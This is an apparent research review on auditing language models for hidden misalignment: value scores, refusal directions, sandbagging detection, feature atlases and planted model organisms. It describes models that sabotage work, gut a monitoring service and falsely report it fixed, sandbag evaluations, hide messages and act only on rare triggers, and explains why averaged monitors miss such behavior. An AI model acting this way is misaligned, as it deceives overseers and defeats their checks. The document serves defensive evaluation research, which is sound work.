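These similarities were also consistent across models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.84. This suggests an evaluator could learn how values are related in one model and reuse some of that knowledge for another. The team also trained a model on 64 different sets of six values. When the values in a set had similar persona vectors, the model was more likely to stick to them after the team inserted into the conversation an answer that violated them. The correlation was 0.43, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.12 for similarity between descriptions.

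### Smaller directions beside refusal

Researchers have also often described refusal of harmful requests with a single direction. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether one direction is enough. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks and compared its internal activity before and after training. They then fitted a linear formula to the change and split it into perpendicular directions, ordered by size.

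In the model's later layers, the largest direction accurately predicted whether the model would refuse, but some smaller directions responded to specific features of a request. In an example from layer 14, one responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and another to the name "ChatGPT" in an instruction to play a role. A third responded to an instruction to begin the reply by saying the model was happy to help. The team linked this direction to the model's ability to recognize PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it succeeds.

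The smaller directions also affected the main one. In the same example, the direction for fictional framing counted slightly against refusal (−0.108), while the largest direction in that layer counted strongly in favor (0.517). These numbers come from a single prompt, so they may not generalize.

Two models could therefore look identical on the main refusal direction when given plain requests, even though only one of them can detect a harmful request hidden in a fictional story. This fits the HarmBench audit, where direct and contextual requests needed separate scores. An evaluator who monitors only the largest direction could miss a weakness to one kind of trick, especially if the test prompts don't include that trick.

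### Broad shifts and narrow triggers

Value scores and persona vectors work best when a change affects most of what a model does. Suppose harmful training shifts every conversation by 0.3 standard deviations along some axis. If the evaluator knows the normal average, 100 conversations are enough to detect the change at three standard errors. Now suppose the shift is 3 standard deviations but occurs only when a rare phrase appears, in 1 conversation out of 10,000. As with rare sabotage on Anthropic's four axes, the average hardly moves, and detecting the change would take about 100 million conversations.

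Misalignment that appears broadly can change into misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and others in which models given common treatments for emergent misalignment passed standard evaluations but still misbehaved in certain contexts. Nadaf found something similar after editing a model's parameters to remove the persona directions. A trigger prompt again raised the model's preference for misaligned answers, although Nadaf tested this at only one setting. A developer who relied on an average score could easily mistake such a model for a repaired one.

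In the running example, whether the scores help depends on why the model sabotaged ten tasks out of 10,000. If it has become slightly more careless or hostile in general, the other 9,990 transcripts should show some sign of this, and a caution score might detect it. If it sabotages only code for one company, those 9,990 transcripts could look exactly like an honest model's.

Recording a position for each transcript, not only for the whole model, helps detect behavior that appears only under a trigger. If the ten sabotage transcripts average 3 standard deviations from the mean along a persona vector, and positions are roughly normally distributed, a cutoff at that point would flag about five of them and 13 or 14 honest ones. Someone could read these in a few hours. This works only if the sample includes the trigger, and a random sample will usually miss a very rare one.

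## Testing the residual for safety information

An evaluator who has kept the transcripts can check whether the value scores left out information about dangerous behavior. The residual, the part of the data that the scores do not reproduce, is never empty, but much of it may be harmless variety in topic and wording. The relevant quantity is the conditional mutual information I(*D*; *T* | *V*), which measures how much information the transcript *T* adds about the dangerous behavior *D* once the value scores *V* are known.

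### Comparing two predictors

This quantity is a difference between two entropies:

I(*D*; *T* | *V*) = H(*D* | *V*) − H(*D* | *T*, *V*).

H(*D* | *V*) is the uncertainty about the behavior that remains after seeing the scores, and H(*D* | *T*, *V*) is what remains after reading the transcript as well. An evaluator can't measure either one directly, but a good predictor's held-out log-loss approximates it. The test takes four steps:

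1. Get a trusted safety label for each transcript, for example from people who read it in full.
2. Train a score predictor, which forecasts the label from the value scores alone.
3. Train a transcript predictor, which uses the scores and the transcript together.
4. Compare their log-losses on transcripts that were not part of the training data.

Suppose that in the running example the score predictor has a held-out loss of 0.0113 bits and the transcript predictor 0.0040. The sabotage label has an entropy of 0.0114 bits, which then splits into three parts:

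| Part of the label's entropy | Bits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the scores | 0.0001 | 1% |
| Predicted only with the transcript | 0.0073 | 64% |
| Not predicted by either | 0.0040 | 35% |

The evaluator would estimate that the value space discarded about 64% of the information in the label. A loss of 0.0073 bits per transcript adds up to 73 bits over 10,000 transcripts, or about 7 bits for each of the ten sabotage transcripts. For a typical sabotage transcript, the transcript predictor raised the probability of sabotage from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8.

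Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. The number of sabotage transcripts in a sample of this size varies by about three either way, so a rough 95% range for the difference is 0.003 to 0.012 bits. With 100 cases among 100,000 transcripts, the range would narrow to about 0.006 to 0.009 bits.

The transcript predictor also receives the scores, because it might otherwise fail to work out from a long transcript how cautious the model was, which the caution score gives directly. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addresses a similar problem in measuring what each layer of a language model adds to a simple baseline when predicting a property such as a word's part of speech. Researchers usually compared a predictor that used only the layer with one that used only the baseline, which penalizes the layer for lacking anything the baseline contains. Hewitt and colleagues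 gave the baseline to both predictors. On ELMo, an early language model, the usual comparison measured 0.20 bits for one layer and 0.16 for the next. The new method measured 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent loss between layers disappeared.

### Why 64% is an estimate and not a bound

A predictor's expected log-loss can't be lower than the true conditional entropy, so both losses tend to be too high. The difference between them can err in either direction, so it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, as McAllester and Stratos (2018) note in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. They still recommend this method because it produced realistic estimates in their experiments.

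A weak score predictor makes the loss of information look too large. If sabotage occurred only at moderate levels of caution, a linear predictor would miss the pattern, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the scores had lost the information. A weak transcript predictor makes the loss look too small. In the running example, a careful person can identify every sabotaged task, so a perfect transcript predictor would have a prediction loss of zero. If the score predictor is already as good as possible, the true share of information lost is therefore 99% rather than 64%.

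The score predictor is easier to check because it has only three inputs. With enough labeled cases, an evaluator can try many kinds of predictor and keep the best. If none gets the loss below 0.0113, most of the remaining error probably comes from the transcript predictor, and the evaluator can treat 64% as a cautious estimate.

Hewitt and colleagues define information relative to a chosen family of predictors. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the original, but that information is of little use to someone without the key. Under their definition, processing can make information more usable even though it can't create any. This may be why outliers in a compressed reward model were a better sign of reward hacking than outliers in an ordinary one.

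The labels need to come from a separate source, because a judge model that both labels the transcripts and predicts the labels will have a loss close to zero even when its labels are wrong. A small difference also provides little evidence about behavior too rare to appear in the sample.

### Pairs with equal scores and different labels

The loss comparison estimates how much information the scores leave out but doesn't identify it. To identify it, an evaluator can find two transcripts with nearly equal scores but very different safety labels and read them side by side.

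Research on image classifiers shows why such pairs can exist even when a classifier performs perfectly on its test data. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network that loses no information until its last step, when it computes its answer from some coordinates and discards the rest. It learned to tell apart points on two nested spheres in 100 dimensions with 100% accuracy. But the team could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. A separate classifier trained only on the discarded coordinates did not have this weakness, so those coordinates contained information about the answer that the network had not used.

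The team then combined the coordinates the network used to classify one photograph with the coordinates it ignored in another. The image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it the first photograph's probabilities for all 1,000 categories. A similar attack worked on a standard network. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual training objective, which rewards a classifier for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. Most methods for fitting value spaces don't use a safety label, so they give even less incentive to keep evidence of danger.

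A network can also treat an image as equivalent to a real photograph when people can't recognize what the image shows. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes work by Feather and colleagues, who generated images that matched a network's internal activity for a real photograph. Images that matched the activity in a deep layer looked like noise, and people did little better than chance at identifying what they showed.

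Those researchers constructed their examples, but an evaluator can search existing transcripts. If the three value scores are independent and normally distributed, a transcript with average scores has about five others among 10,000 within 0.1 standard deviations on every score. Most of the ten sabotage transcripts would therefore have a close match unless their scores were unusual. In a typical pair, both replies might be equally warm and cautious and report that the program now works, but one contains a command halfway through that disables a test. The evaluator would then know to add a flag for changes to tests.

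Many of the most striking pairs may be labeling errors, because a judge's false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases, so someone has to read the pairs before drawing conclusions. Two scores should count as "nearly equal" only if they differ by less than the judge's scores do when it grades the same transcript twice. Even a clear pair shows only that the scores missed something, possibly in only one case.

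An evaluator can also create pairs by adding sabotage to an honest transcript and checking whether the scores move. The evaluator should compare the sabotage edit with a harmless edit of the same size, because comparing it with an ordinary paraphrase can mislead. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) tested whether embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent meaning, distinguish a reversed decision from a restated one. Reversing a decision can take one extra word, while restating it replaces many. When the comparison ignored this difference, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 cases. When word overlap was balanced, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

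Making scores more stable can worsen this problem. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that defenses against tiny changes to images of handwritten digits also made classifiers keep the same label when a change turned one digit into another. Similarly, training a value score to stay the same across paraphrases could make it insensitive to a short command that matters.

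### Answer patterns that an ability score can't explain

Some checks on the residual don't need a safety label. Item response theory gives the probability that a model of a given ability passes each item, so an evaluator can ask how surprising the model's actual answers are. The usual statistic is

*l*_z = (*l* − E[*l*]) / √Var(*l*).

Here *l* is the logarithm of the probability the theory assigns to the model's full pattern of answers. E[*l*] and Var(*l*) are the mean and variance of *l* for models of that ability. A large negative value means the pattern is unlikely.

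Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of five easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of five hard ones. If it passes all the easy items and none of the hard ones, *l*_z is +1.05. If it passes three easy items and two hard ones, *l*_z is −3.16. Both patterns have five passes out of ten, and they give the same ability estimate if all items discriminate equally well.

Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, explains that *l*_z varies less than a standard normal variable when its formula uses an estimated ability instead of the true one. A cutoff for suspicious values based on the normal distribution therefore flags too few cases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided this by setting their cutoff at −0.87, the 10th percentile among 171 ordinary models, rather than the normal distribution's −1.28. By design, their cutoff flags 10% of ordinary models.

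The team used *l*_z to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately changes its behavior on a test. Sandbagging usually means hiding an ability, but these models hid unsafe behavior. A system prompt told each model that it was being evaluated and to be as cautious as possible. Some prompts applied this instruction to every item, some only to the harm category in which the model was weakest, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The auditor received no examples of sandbagging and no clean results from the suspect model.

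| When the model was extra cautious | Runs that *l*_z flagged |
|---|---|
| In its weakest harm category | 90% |
| When a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every item | 35% |

*l*_z caught 80% to 100% of the selective sandbagging, depending on how the team worded the prompt. The sandbagging models' estimated abilities had risen by only 0.24 to 0.35 units, so someone looking only at the ability score would probably have missed the change. This is direct evidence that the residual of a safety score can contain safety-relevant signal.

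Uniform sandbagging is harder to detect this way because a model that is stricter on everything looks like an ordinary strict model. But its ability shifts by a median of 1.69 units, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added an ability-shift test, which re-estimates the model's ability from 40 items and compares the result with an earlier estimate. This test caught 84% of the uniform cases, and the two tests together caught 94% to 97% of runs in every group. However, the ability-shift test requires a trustworthy earlier estimate, and an honest update to the model could also trigger it.

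Each group had only about 30 runs, so the 35% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 55%. The team also notes that its models were prompted to sandbag, and that models trained to do so might be harder to catch. A model that knew how difficult each item was could try to fail in a believable pattern.

### Models with matched abilities

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also provide a version of the equal-score search for whole models. In 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs formed from their 134 models, a 40-item test could distinguish the two models on at least one of the eight benchmarks. The other 41 pairs had matching abilities on all eight. In 24 of them, the models were versions or sizes of a model from the same developer, and in 17 they came from different developers. Yet the models in a matched pair gave different results on a median of 1,052 items, about 21% of the suite.

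Item response theory predicts substantial disagreement even between models of equal ability, so that number is less alarming than it sounds. If two models each had an independent 88% chance of passing every item, they would also disagree on about 21% of them. Some of the disagreement is noise. When the team repeated a benchmark on the same model, a typical model's results differed between runs on 2.8% of the Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of the TruthfulQA items, where the scoring method is more sensitive to small changes.

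The abilities also don't record which items each model failed. The two models in a pair could have matching scores even if one failed on requests for insults and the other on requests for weapons. The count of 1,052 can't show how often this happens, so an evaluator would need to sort the disagreements by severity and read the worst.

The individual answers can also identify a model. The team collected answers to 500 items from 16 models that developers offer online and compared them with stored answers. This fingerprint test identified 13 of 14 distinct models. It did not separate two listings whose answers differed from each other less than either listing's own answers varied, probably because they were the same model. Another model's answers differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, when resampling would explain only 2.0%. An evaluator can use the test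 to check whether a published score still describes the model that customers are using, but a changed fingerprint doesn't show that the model has become more dangerous.

### Reference feature atlases

With access to a model's internal activity, an evaluator can measure a residual there too. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a new model with a panel of models that researchers have already studied. Their method has three steps:

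1. Train one dictionary of 65,536 features on the internal activity of four reference models, and interpret the features once.
2. Keep the dictionary fixed and fit a linear map that reconstructs as much of the new model's activity as possible from those features.
3. Subtract the reconstruction, and train a second, smaller dictionary on what is left.

The evaluator then gets two reports. The atlas channel describes the new model in terms of familiar features, and the residual channel lists features that the reference models couldn't account for. This design is useful for any summary because it reports the discarded part separately, so someone can examine it. Even with tens of thousands of features, the atlases left 59% of the variance in one new model's activity unexplained and 73% in another's.

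Wu and Che tested the residual channel by training Mistral and Qwen to pursue hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They ranked the residual features by how much more active each was on prompts that brought out the objective than on control prompts. A feature for the hidden objective ranked first in all six runs. By comparison, the best such feature on Mistral had an average rank of 12 in a dictionary trained on Mistral alone and 9 in one trained on Mistral and a single reference model. Suppressing the top six residual directions reduced the behavior from 100% of answers to zero, and the behavior remained absent from control answers.

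These results are strong, but the test was easier than a real audit. The ranking relied on prompts known to produce the hidden behavior, and an auditor who had never heard of Lunaria Mousse would have had no reason to ask about desserts.

The residual also depends on which models are in the reference panel. In Qwen, Wu and Che found residual features related to emergency powers and to suspending the media during unrest. Suppressing them reduced the share of social-issue answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42%. The four reference models were all trained in the West, and with more models like Qwen in the panel, the same features might have gone into the atlas channel. A dangerous behavior shared by every reference model would go there too. Wu and Che describe residual evidence as "not automatically unsafe" but a high priority for review, which seems right.

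### Searching for behavior that nobody has named

The main objection to these tests is that an evaluator can't label a behavior nobody has thought of. The objection holds for the loss comparison and the search for pairs. If the evaluator has labels only for sabotage, a result of zero means only that the scores kept the information about sabotage. The model might still be deceiving users in a way no label covers.

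A search without labels can sometimes find the behavior first. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) look for actions that are more common in one group of transcripts than in others, such as those from one model or benchmark. Their software summarizes each action, places similar summaries close together on a map, and highlights areas where one group is unusually dense. A person then reads a few actions from those areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

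The team used this to find a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which models rewrite code that the organizers have removed. The original code was still in the project's version history, and some models were copying it. After the organizers fixed the flaw, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. In three tests, including this one, a reviewer who followed the software's suggested order would typically reach the first clear case within four actions. Random sampling took 6 to 23 times as many actions.

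A judge model might well have missed the problem. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it labeled the action a routine step. It identified the exploit only after reading a report of the issue.

This method has several limits:

- It works best with a comparison group in which the behavior is less common. If every model copies the code equally often, no area stands out.
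- Very rare behavior may not form a visible group. The exploits made up 1.1% and 2.0% of the actions in two of the tests. If each transcript in the running example contains 30 actions, the ten acts of sabotage are about 0.003% of the total.
- Unusual actions are often harmless. One model may simply prefer a different way of finding bugs.

Searching for whatever is rare, without a comparison group, has a deeper problem. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even the exact probability distribution of the data isn't enough to identify which points are abnormal. Suppose transcripts range from 10 to 10,000 words and are spread evenly over the logarithm of length. If length is measured in words, transcripts are 100 times less dense around 5,000 words than around 50, so the long ones look like outliers, but on the logarithmic scale both regions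 are equally dense. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can make every point look equally normal, so the searcher needs a prior idea of which differences matter. An unlabeled search therefore also depends on human choices, although they are less specific than a label. In one of the Hodoscope tests, skipping the summaries increased the number of actions a reviewer had to read from about 3 to 31.

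Searching a model's internal activity for anomalies has also given uneven results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. They trained detectors on the models' normal activity, using easy questions with correct answers, then tested whether the detectors could flag the faulty rule on harder questions. Some detectors worked very well on arithmetic, but on other subjects many did little better than chance with Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked for every model and task. The researchers conclude that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low but must improve before they are relied on when the stakes are high.

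An evaluator can also choose which transcripts to read by looking for inconsistent results. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, because the model may have found a shortcut. It also suggests reading cases where a model solved much harder tasks while failing easier ones, which applies the idea behind *l*_z without the statistics.

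Once someone has found and named a behavior, the evaluator can label it in the stored transcripts and run the loss comparison. Examples from the search can also help a judge model do the labeling, but only if the judge labels poorly without them. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of several judges. This raised GPT-4o-mini's chance of rating a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random honest one from 62% to 68%. It lowered the chance for GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger judge, from 97% to 93%, possibly because the examples drew its attention away from other kinds of cheating.

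## Planting known behaviors to test the summary

The tests in the previous section mostly rely on transcripts in which someone has already found the dangerous behavior. An evaluator without such transcripts can produce them by training a known behavior into a copy of the model. Researchers call this copy a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. The evaluator knows what the planted behavior is and how often it occurs, so if the value scores don't change, the evaluator can tell that they don't reflect it.

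### Setting the rate

A controlled-rate test looks for the lowest rate at which the value scores move:

1. Train the behavior into one copy of the model so that it appears only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase in the prompt.
2. Train a second copy in the same way on harmless examples, as a control. Training can change a model's scores even when it teaches nothing harmful.
3. Mix triggered prompts into the usual evaluation prompts in a known proportion.
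4. Run the whole evaluation on both copies, from sampling to the final scores.
5. Lower the proportion until the two copies' scores no longer differ by more than chance.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) defines the target-behavior rate as the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the behavior. If this rate is 80% and 1 in 800 prompts contains the trigger, triggered behavior appears on 1 in 1,000 prompts overall. A few hundred triggered prompts are enough to measure the 80%, but measuring the overall rate to within a fifth of its value would take about 100,000 ordinary transcripts. The evaluator also has to check whether the model shows the behavior without the trigger, since doing so on just 0.1% of untriggered prompts would double the overall rate.

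Averaging the planted model's parameters with the original's can also lower the rate, but the size of the drop is hard to control. In one model that Wang and colleagues trained to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, the rate stayed above 70% when they kept four fifths of the trained change and fell below their minimum only when they kept three fifths or less.

### When the average moves

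Suppose an evaluator scores 10,000 transcripts on one axis. The scores of ordinary transcripts have a standard deviation of 1, and the planted behavior shifts the score of each affected transcript by 3. If a share *p* of the transcripts contain the behavior, the average score moves by 3*p*. The standard error of the average is 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so the average moves by two standard errors only when *p* reaches 0.02/3, or about 1 in 150.

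| Rate of the behavior | Expected cases in 10,000 | Shift of the average, in standard errors | Chance that an alarm that catches every case goes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 3 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 150 | 67 | 2 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.3 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.03 | 63% |

Even a limit of 1 in 150 is optimistic, because at that rate chance would keep the measured shift below two standard errors about half the time. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows the normal average exactly. Estimating that average from 10,000 control transcripts raises the limit to about 1 in 106.

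No real alarm catches every case, but the cutoff on single transcripts described earlier still does better than the average using the same scores. If the scores are normally distributed, a cutoff at 3 flags about half of the affected transcripts and about 13.5 in 10,000 honest ones, with a standard deviation of 3.7. The number of flagged transcripts therefore rises by two standard deviations when the behavior occurs in about 1 in 680 transcripts, so the cutoff is more than four times as sensitive as the average.

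The arithmetic can't replace the experiment, because training a model to sabotage a few tasks might also make it slightly less cautious in all the others. A 0.02 shift in every transcript's score would move the average as much as sabotage in 1 of every 150 transcripts. A simpler test, in which the evaluator inserts sabotaged transcripts into an honest model's results, would miss such side effects.

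### Three saboteurs with ordinary averages

An Anthropic experiment published in January 2026 shows how averaging can hide planted sabotage. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic. When someone asked one version to repair a crashing service that monitors other models, it emptied the lists of patterns the service searched for, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

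The team ran its usual Petri audit on the saboteurs and two benign models, with about 2,100 transcripts for each model. The saboteur trained to do as much damage as possible had clearly higher average scores for misbehavior. The averages for the other two, which were trained on subtler sabotage, did not stand out from those of the benign models, even on a score for unprompted sabotage of Anthropic. Yet the sabotage almost always showed up in the scores of individual transcripts. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

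The scores for individual transcripts therefore still showed the evidence, but the average hid it. If the assumptions in the previous calculation held here, the difference between two models with 2,100 transcripts each would reach two standard errors only if the behavior appeared in at least about 1 in 49 transcripts. These averages measured misbehavior directly, so a value space with no axis for sabotage would probably do worse.

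However, this result depends on which models the saboteurs are compared with. The benign models were unusually erratic, and Treutlein and colleagues note that all three saboteurs would have stood out against the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The saboteurs also made no special effort to hide. The team expects that a model that does only slightly worse work, in ways that look like honest mistakes, would be much harder to catch from single transcripts. Auditors might then need to look at averages, such as the model's mean performance on a set of tasks.

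### AuditBench and its 14 behaviors

A larger test from February 2026 compares many auditing tools on the same planted behaviors. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 14 behaviors into Llama 3.3 70B:

- **Treatment of users:** flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, encouraging emotional attachment, becoming ever more peppy during a conversation, promoting itself, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.
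- **Opinions and loyalties:** withholding information from users who might harm animals, defending the dignity of inanimate objects, skepticism toward AI regulation, and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.
- **Technical work:** faking solutions to impossible programming problems, inventing citations about AI safety, writing reward functions that a model could exploit, and hiding messages about AI welfare in synthetic data.

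A value space with axes for warmth or deference might detect several behaviors in the first group. The technical behaviors are more like the sabotage in the running example, and a model could do any of them in an ordinary, helpful tone.

The team planted each behavior by training models either on example conversations or on invented documents that describe the model as having the behavior. It then used two methods to train the models not to confess, for a total of 56 models. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The investigator succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behavior.

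| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Completing raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The first three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri's results | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

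The Petri result is the most relevant to summaries. The team ran Petri's default scenarios on each model and gave the investigator summaries of the 50 transcripts that scored as most concerning or bizarre. The investigator could also open the full transcripts. With Petri, it found the deference behavior in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without it, but found the animal welfare behavior in 37 runs, down from 60.

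Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the investigator relied too much on the summaries. It questioned the model about a third as often when it read them, and half of these runs tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. A summary can therefore do harm by drawing attention away from what it leaves out. In another case, the summaries accurately described a model's rising enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

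The training method affected the success rate as much as the choice of tool did. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest training combination and 22.2% for the hardest. A developer who tested an audit only on the easiest models would greatly overestimate how well it works.

AuditBench did not vary how often the behaviors occur, so it can't show how rare a behavior has to be before an audit misses it. It also measures whether an investigator can name the behavior, which is harder than noticing that a score has changed.

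### Six planted behaviors that failed a check

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used some of the AuditBench models to test a different way of finding hidden behavior. Their method, published in November 2026, has four steps:

1. Choose a suspected behavior and write a few hundred blatant examples of it.
2. Train the model on them briefly, updating only a small random share of the trainable parameters.
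3. Measure how strongly the model now shows the behavior, relative to a copy in which all of these parameters could change.
4. Compare the result with a model that lacks the behavior, or with the same model trained on an unrelated behavior.

A model that already has the behavior should need fewer of its parameters trained before it shows the behavior openly than a model that lacks it. In the first experiments, each planted model misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its responses. Ten attempts to make the models reveal this, such as writing the start of a confession for them, failed to distinguish them from honest controls. Training 5% of the parameters distinguished the planted model from its control in all five pairs.

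Unlike the residual tests, this method can work even if no evaluation prompt triggers the behavior, because it doesn't need transcripts of it.

Before using the AuditBench models, Kane and colleagues preregistered a check that each model showed its planted behavior. The model had to show the behavior on more than 50% of prompts designed to trigger it, and its rate had to be clearly more than 20 percentage points above that of the original Qwen3-14B. Only 7 of 13 models passed. The planted behaviors in the six that failed were flattery, self-promotion, deferring to users, loyalty to Russia, exploitable reward functions and hidden messages in synthetic data.

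This matters for every test with planted behavior, because a tool that finds nothing is correct if the model doesn't have the behavior. It doesn't directly undermine the success rates above, because those come from the Llama versions and Kane and colleagues tested the Qwen versions. A model could also fail the check because the original model already behaved similarly, which is plausible for flattery.

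The method worked on all seven models that passed, most clearly with 10% to 20% of the parameters. The training examples only had to be related to the planted behavior. For the model skeptical of AI regulation, for instance, the examples dismissed internal safety reviews and argued for rapid deployment.

Seven successes out of seven are encouraging, but the selection removed the hardest cases, and the team did not estimate how often the method would give a false alarm or miss a behavior. The method also requires someone to already suspect the behavior, and it doesn't identify what triggers it.

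### Compressed models that invent steps

A July 2026 study gives a measured example of a set of summary checks that missed a specific failure. Developers often compress a language model to make it cheaper to run, then use a few standard measurements to decide whether it still works. Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, describe three of them:

- **Perplexity** measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A common rule accepts a compressed model if its perplexity is at most 1.15 times the original's.
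- **Accuracy** is the share of correct answers on a test such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.
- **Fidelity** measures how closely the compressed model's internal activity matches the original's when both receive random inputs.

They then tested for invented steps, which none of these measures captures. They gave each model two written procedures, asked it to list the steps of one, and counted a step as "invented" if it was not in that procedure.

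Low-rank compression keeps only the strongest directions in each table of parameters, much as principal component analysis does with data. Pruning sets the smallest parameters to zero.

| Model | Compression | Perplexity relative to the original | Change in invented steps per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Low-rank | 1.07 | +1.73 |
| Mistral-7B | Pruning | 1.18 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Low-rank | 1.17 | +0.21 |
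| Qwen3-8B | Pruning | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mild low-rank | 1.09 | +0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stronger low-rank | 1.29 | +1.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pruning | 1.29 | +0.07 |

Mistral is the clearest case. The low-rank version easily passed the perplexity check but added almost two wrong steps to a typical answer. Pruning raised perplexity more but caused no clear increase in invented steps, so a developer could not have detected the problem from the size of the perplexity change.

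The paper's claim that models from three families pass every check is too strong. Qwen's perplexity is slightly over the limit of 1.15, and the Llama version that clearly invented steps would have failed the check. The paper also doesn't list the accuracy scores of these versions. An "invented" step could have been copied from the other procedure, which would be a mistake but not a fabrication.

Kennedy and Kennedy also found that they could predict the failure from just two numbers, the size of the compression error and how much of it lies in a few directions. Using both, they correctly classified all six compressed versions of Mistral and Llama, but they had fitted the cutoffs to those same six. Two measures chosen for this failure detected the invented steps, while three general measures of quality missed them, so the choice of measures mattered more than their number.

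### How value spaces have done so far

No published study appears to have planted a behavior at a series of known rates and recorded the rate at which scores in a value space first changed. The arithmetic above is therefore an untested prediction for Anthropic's four axes, EigenBench and similar systems.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) describes the closest experiment, in which deliberately misaligned models answered a questionnaire about moral values. To misalign the models, the team trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code. The questionnaire scores six dimensions, including care, loyalty and authority. The team rescaled the scores so that −0.5 is the end each original model leaned toward and +0.5 is the opposite end.

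| Models | Harmfulness (0 to 1) | Average questionnaire score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | −0.17 |
| Trained on wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | +0.09 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | −0.29 |

The questionnaire clearly showed the change in the trivia models. The code models had also become much more harmful, but their scores moved slightly further in the direction the original models already leaned. Someone who looked only at the average score might have concluded that the code models' values had become stronger.

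Vaugrante and colleagues attribute some of the inconsistency to ambiguous questions. Part of the gap may also come from how they measured harm. They generated ten answers to each harmful prompt and kept the worst, but the questionnaire scores were averages, so the two columns measure different things. The experiment shows that a small value space can miss even a broad change, but it provides little evidence about rare behavior.

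*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trains models on ratings from value surveys, then measures whether their answers to other survey questions and their behavior on benchmarks change. An evaluator could use such models to check whether a model's score on an axis changes when a developer deliberately changes the value that axis describes. This would be a useful first test, because an axis that fails it is unlikely to detect something rarer.

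### How planted behaviors differ from natural ones

The main objection to these tests is that a planted behavior may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. Training a model on one narrow behavior can also damage it in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 80 released models trained to follow a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' conversation quality had fallen to about 86% of the original's, and a judge model could distinguish their written reasoning from the original's roughly three times in four. Such damage might change a value score even if the score had no connection to the planted behavior.

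The damage doesn't bias audits in a consistent direction. In 19 models from another collection, a tool that reads unfinished predictions from a model's internal activity picked up the planted behavior more clearly in models that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). This suggests that damage made the behavior harder to find. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training leaves recognizable traces, which may make planted behaviors easier to find than natural ones.

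Those 19 models come from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which planted three harmless behaviors in several ways. One behavior is mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military. The paper's main finding is that results from tools that examine a model's internals depend strongly on the training method. An evaluator should therefore plant each behavior in several ways and be suspicious of a detection limit that holds for only one of them.

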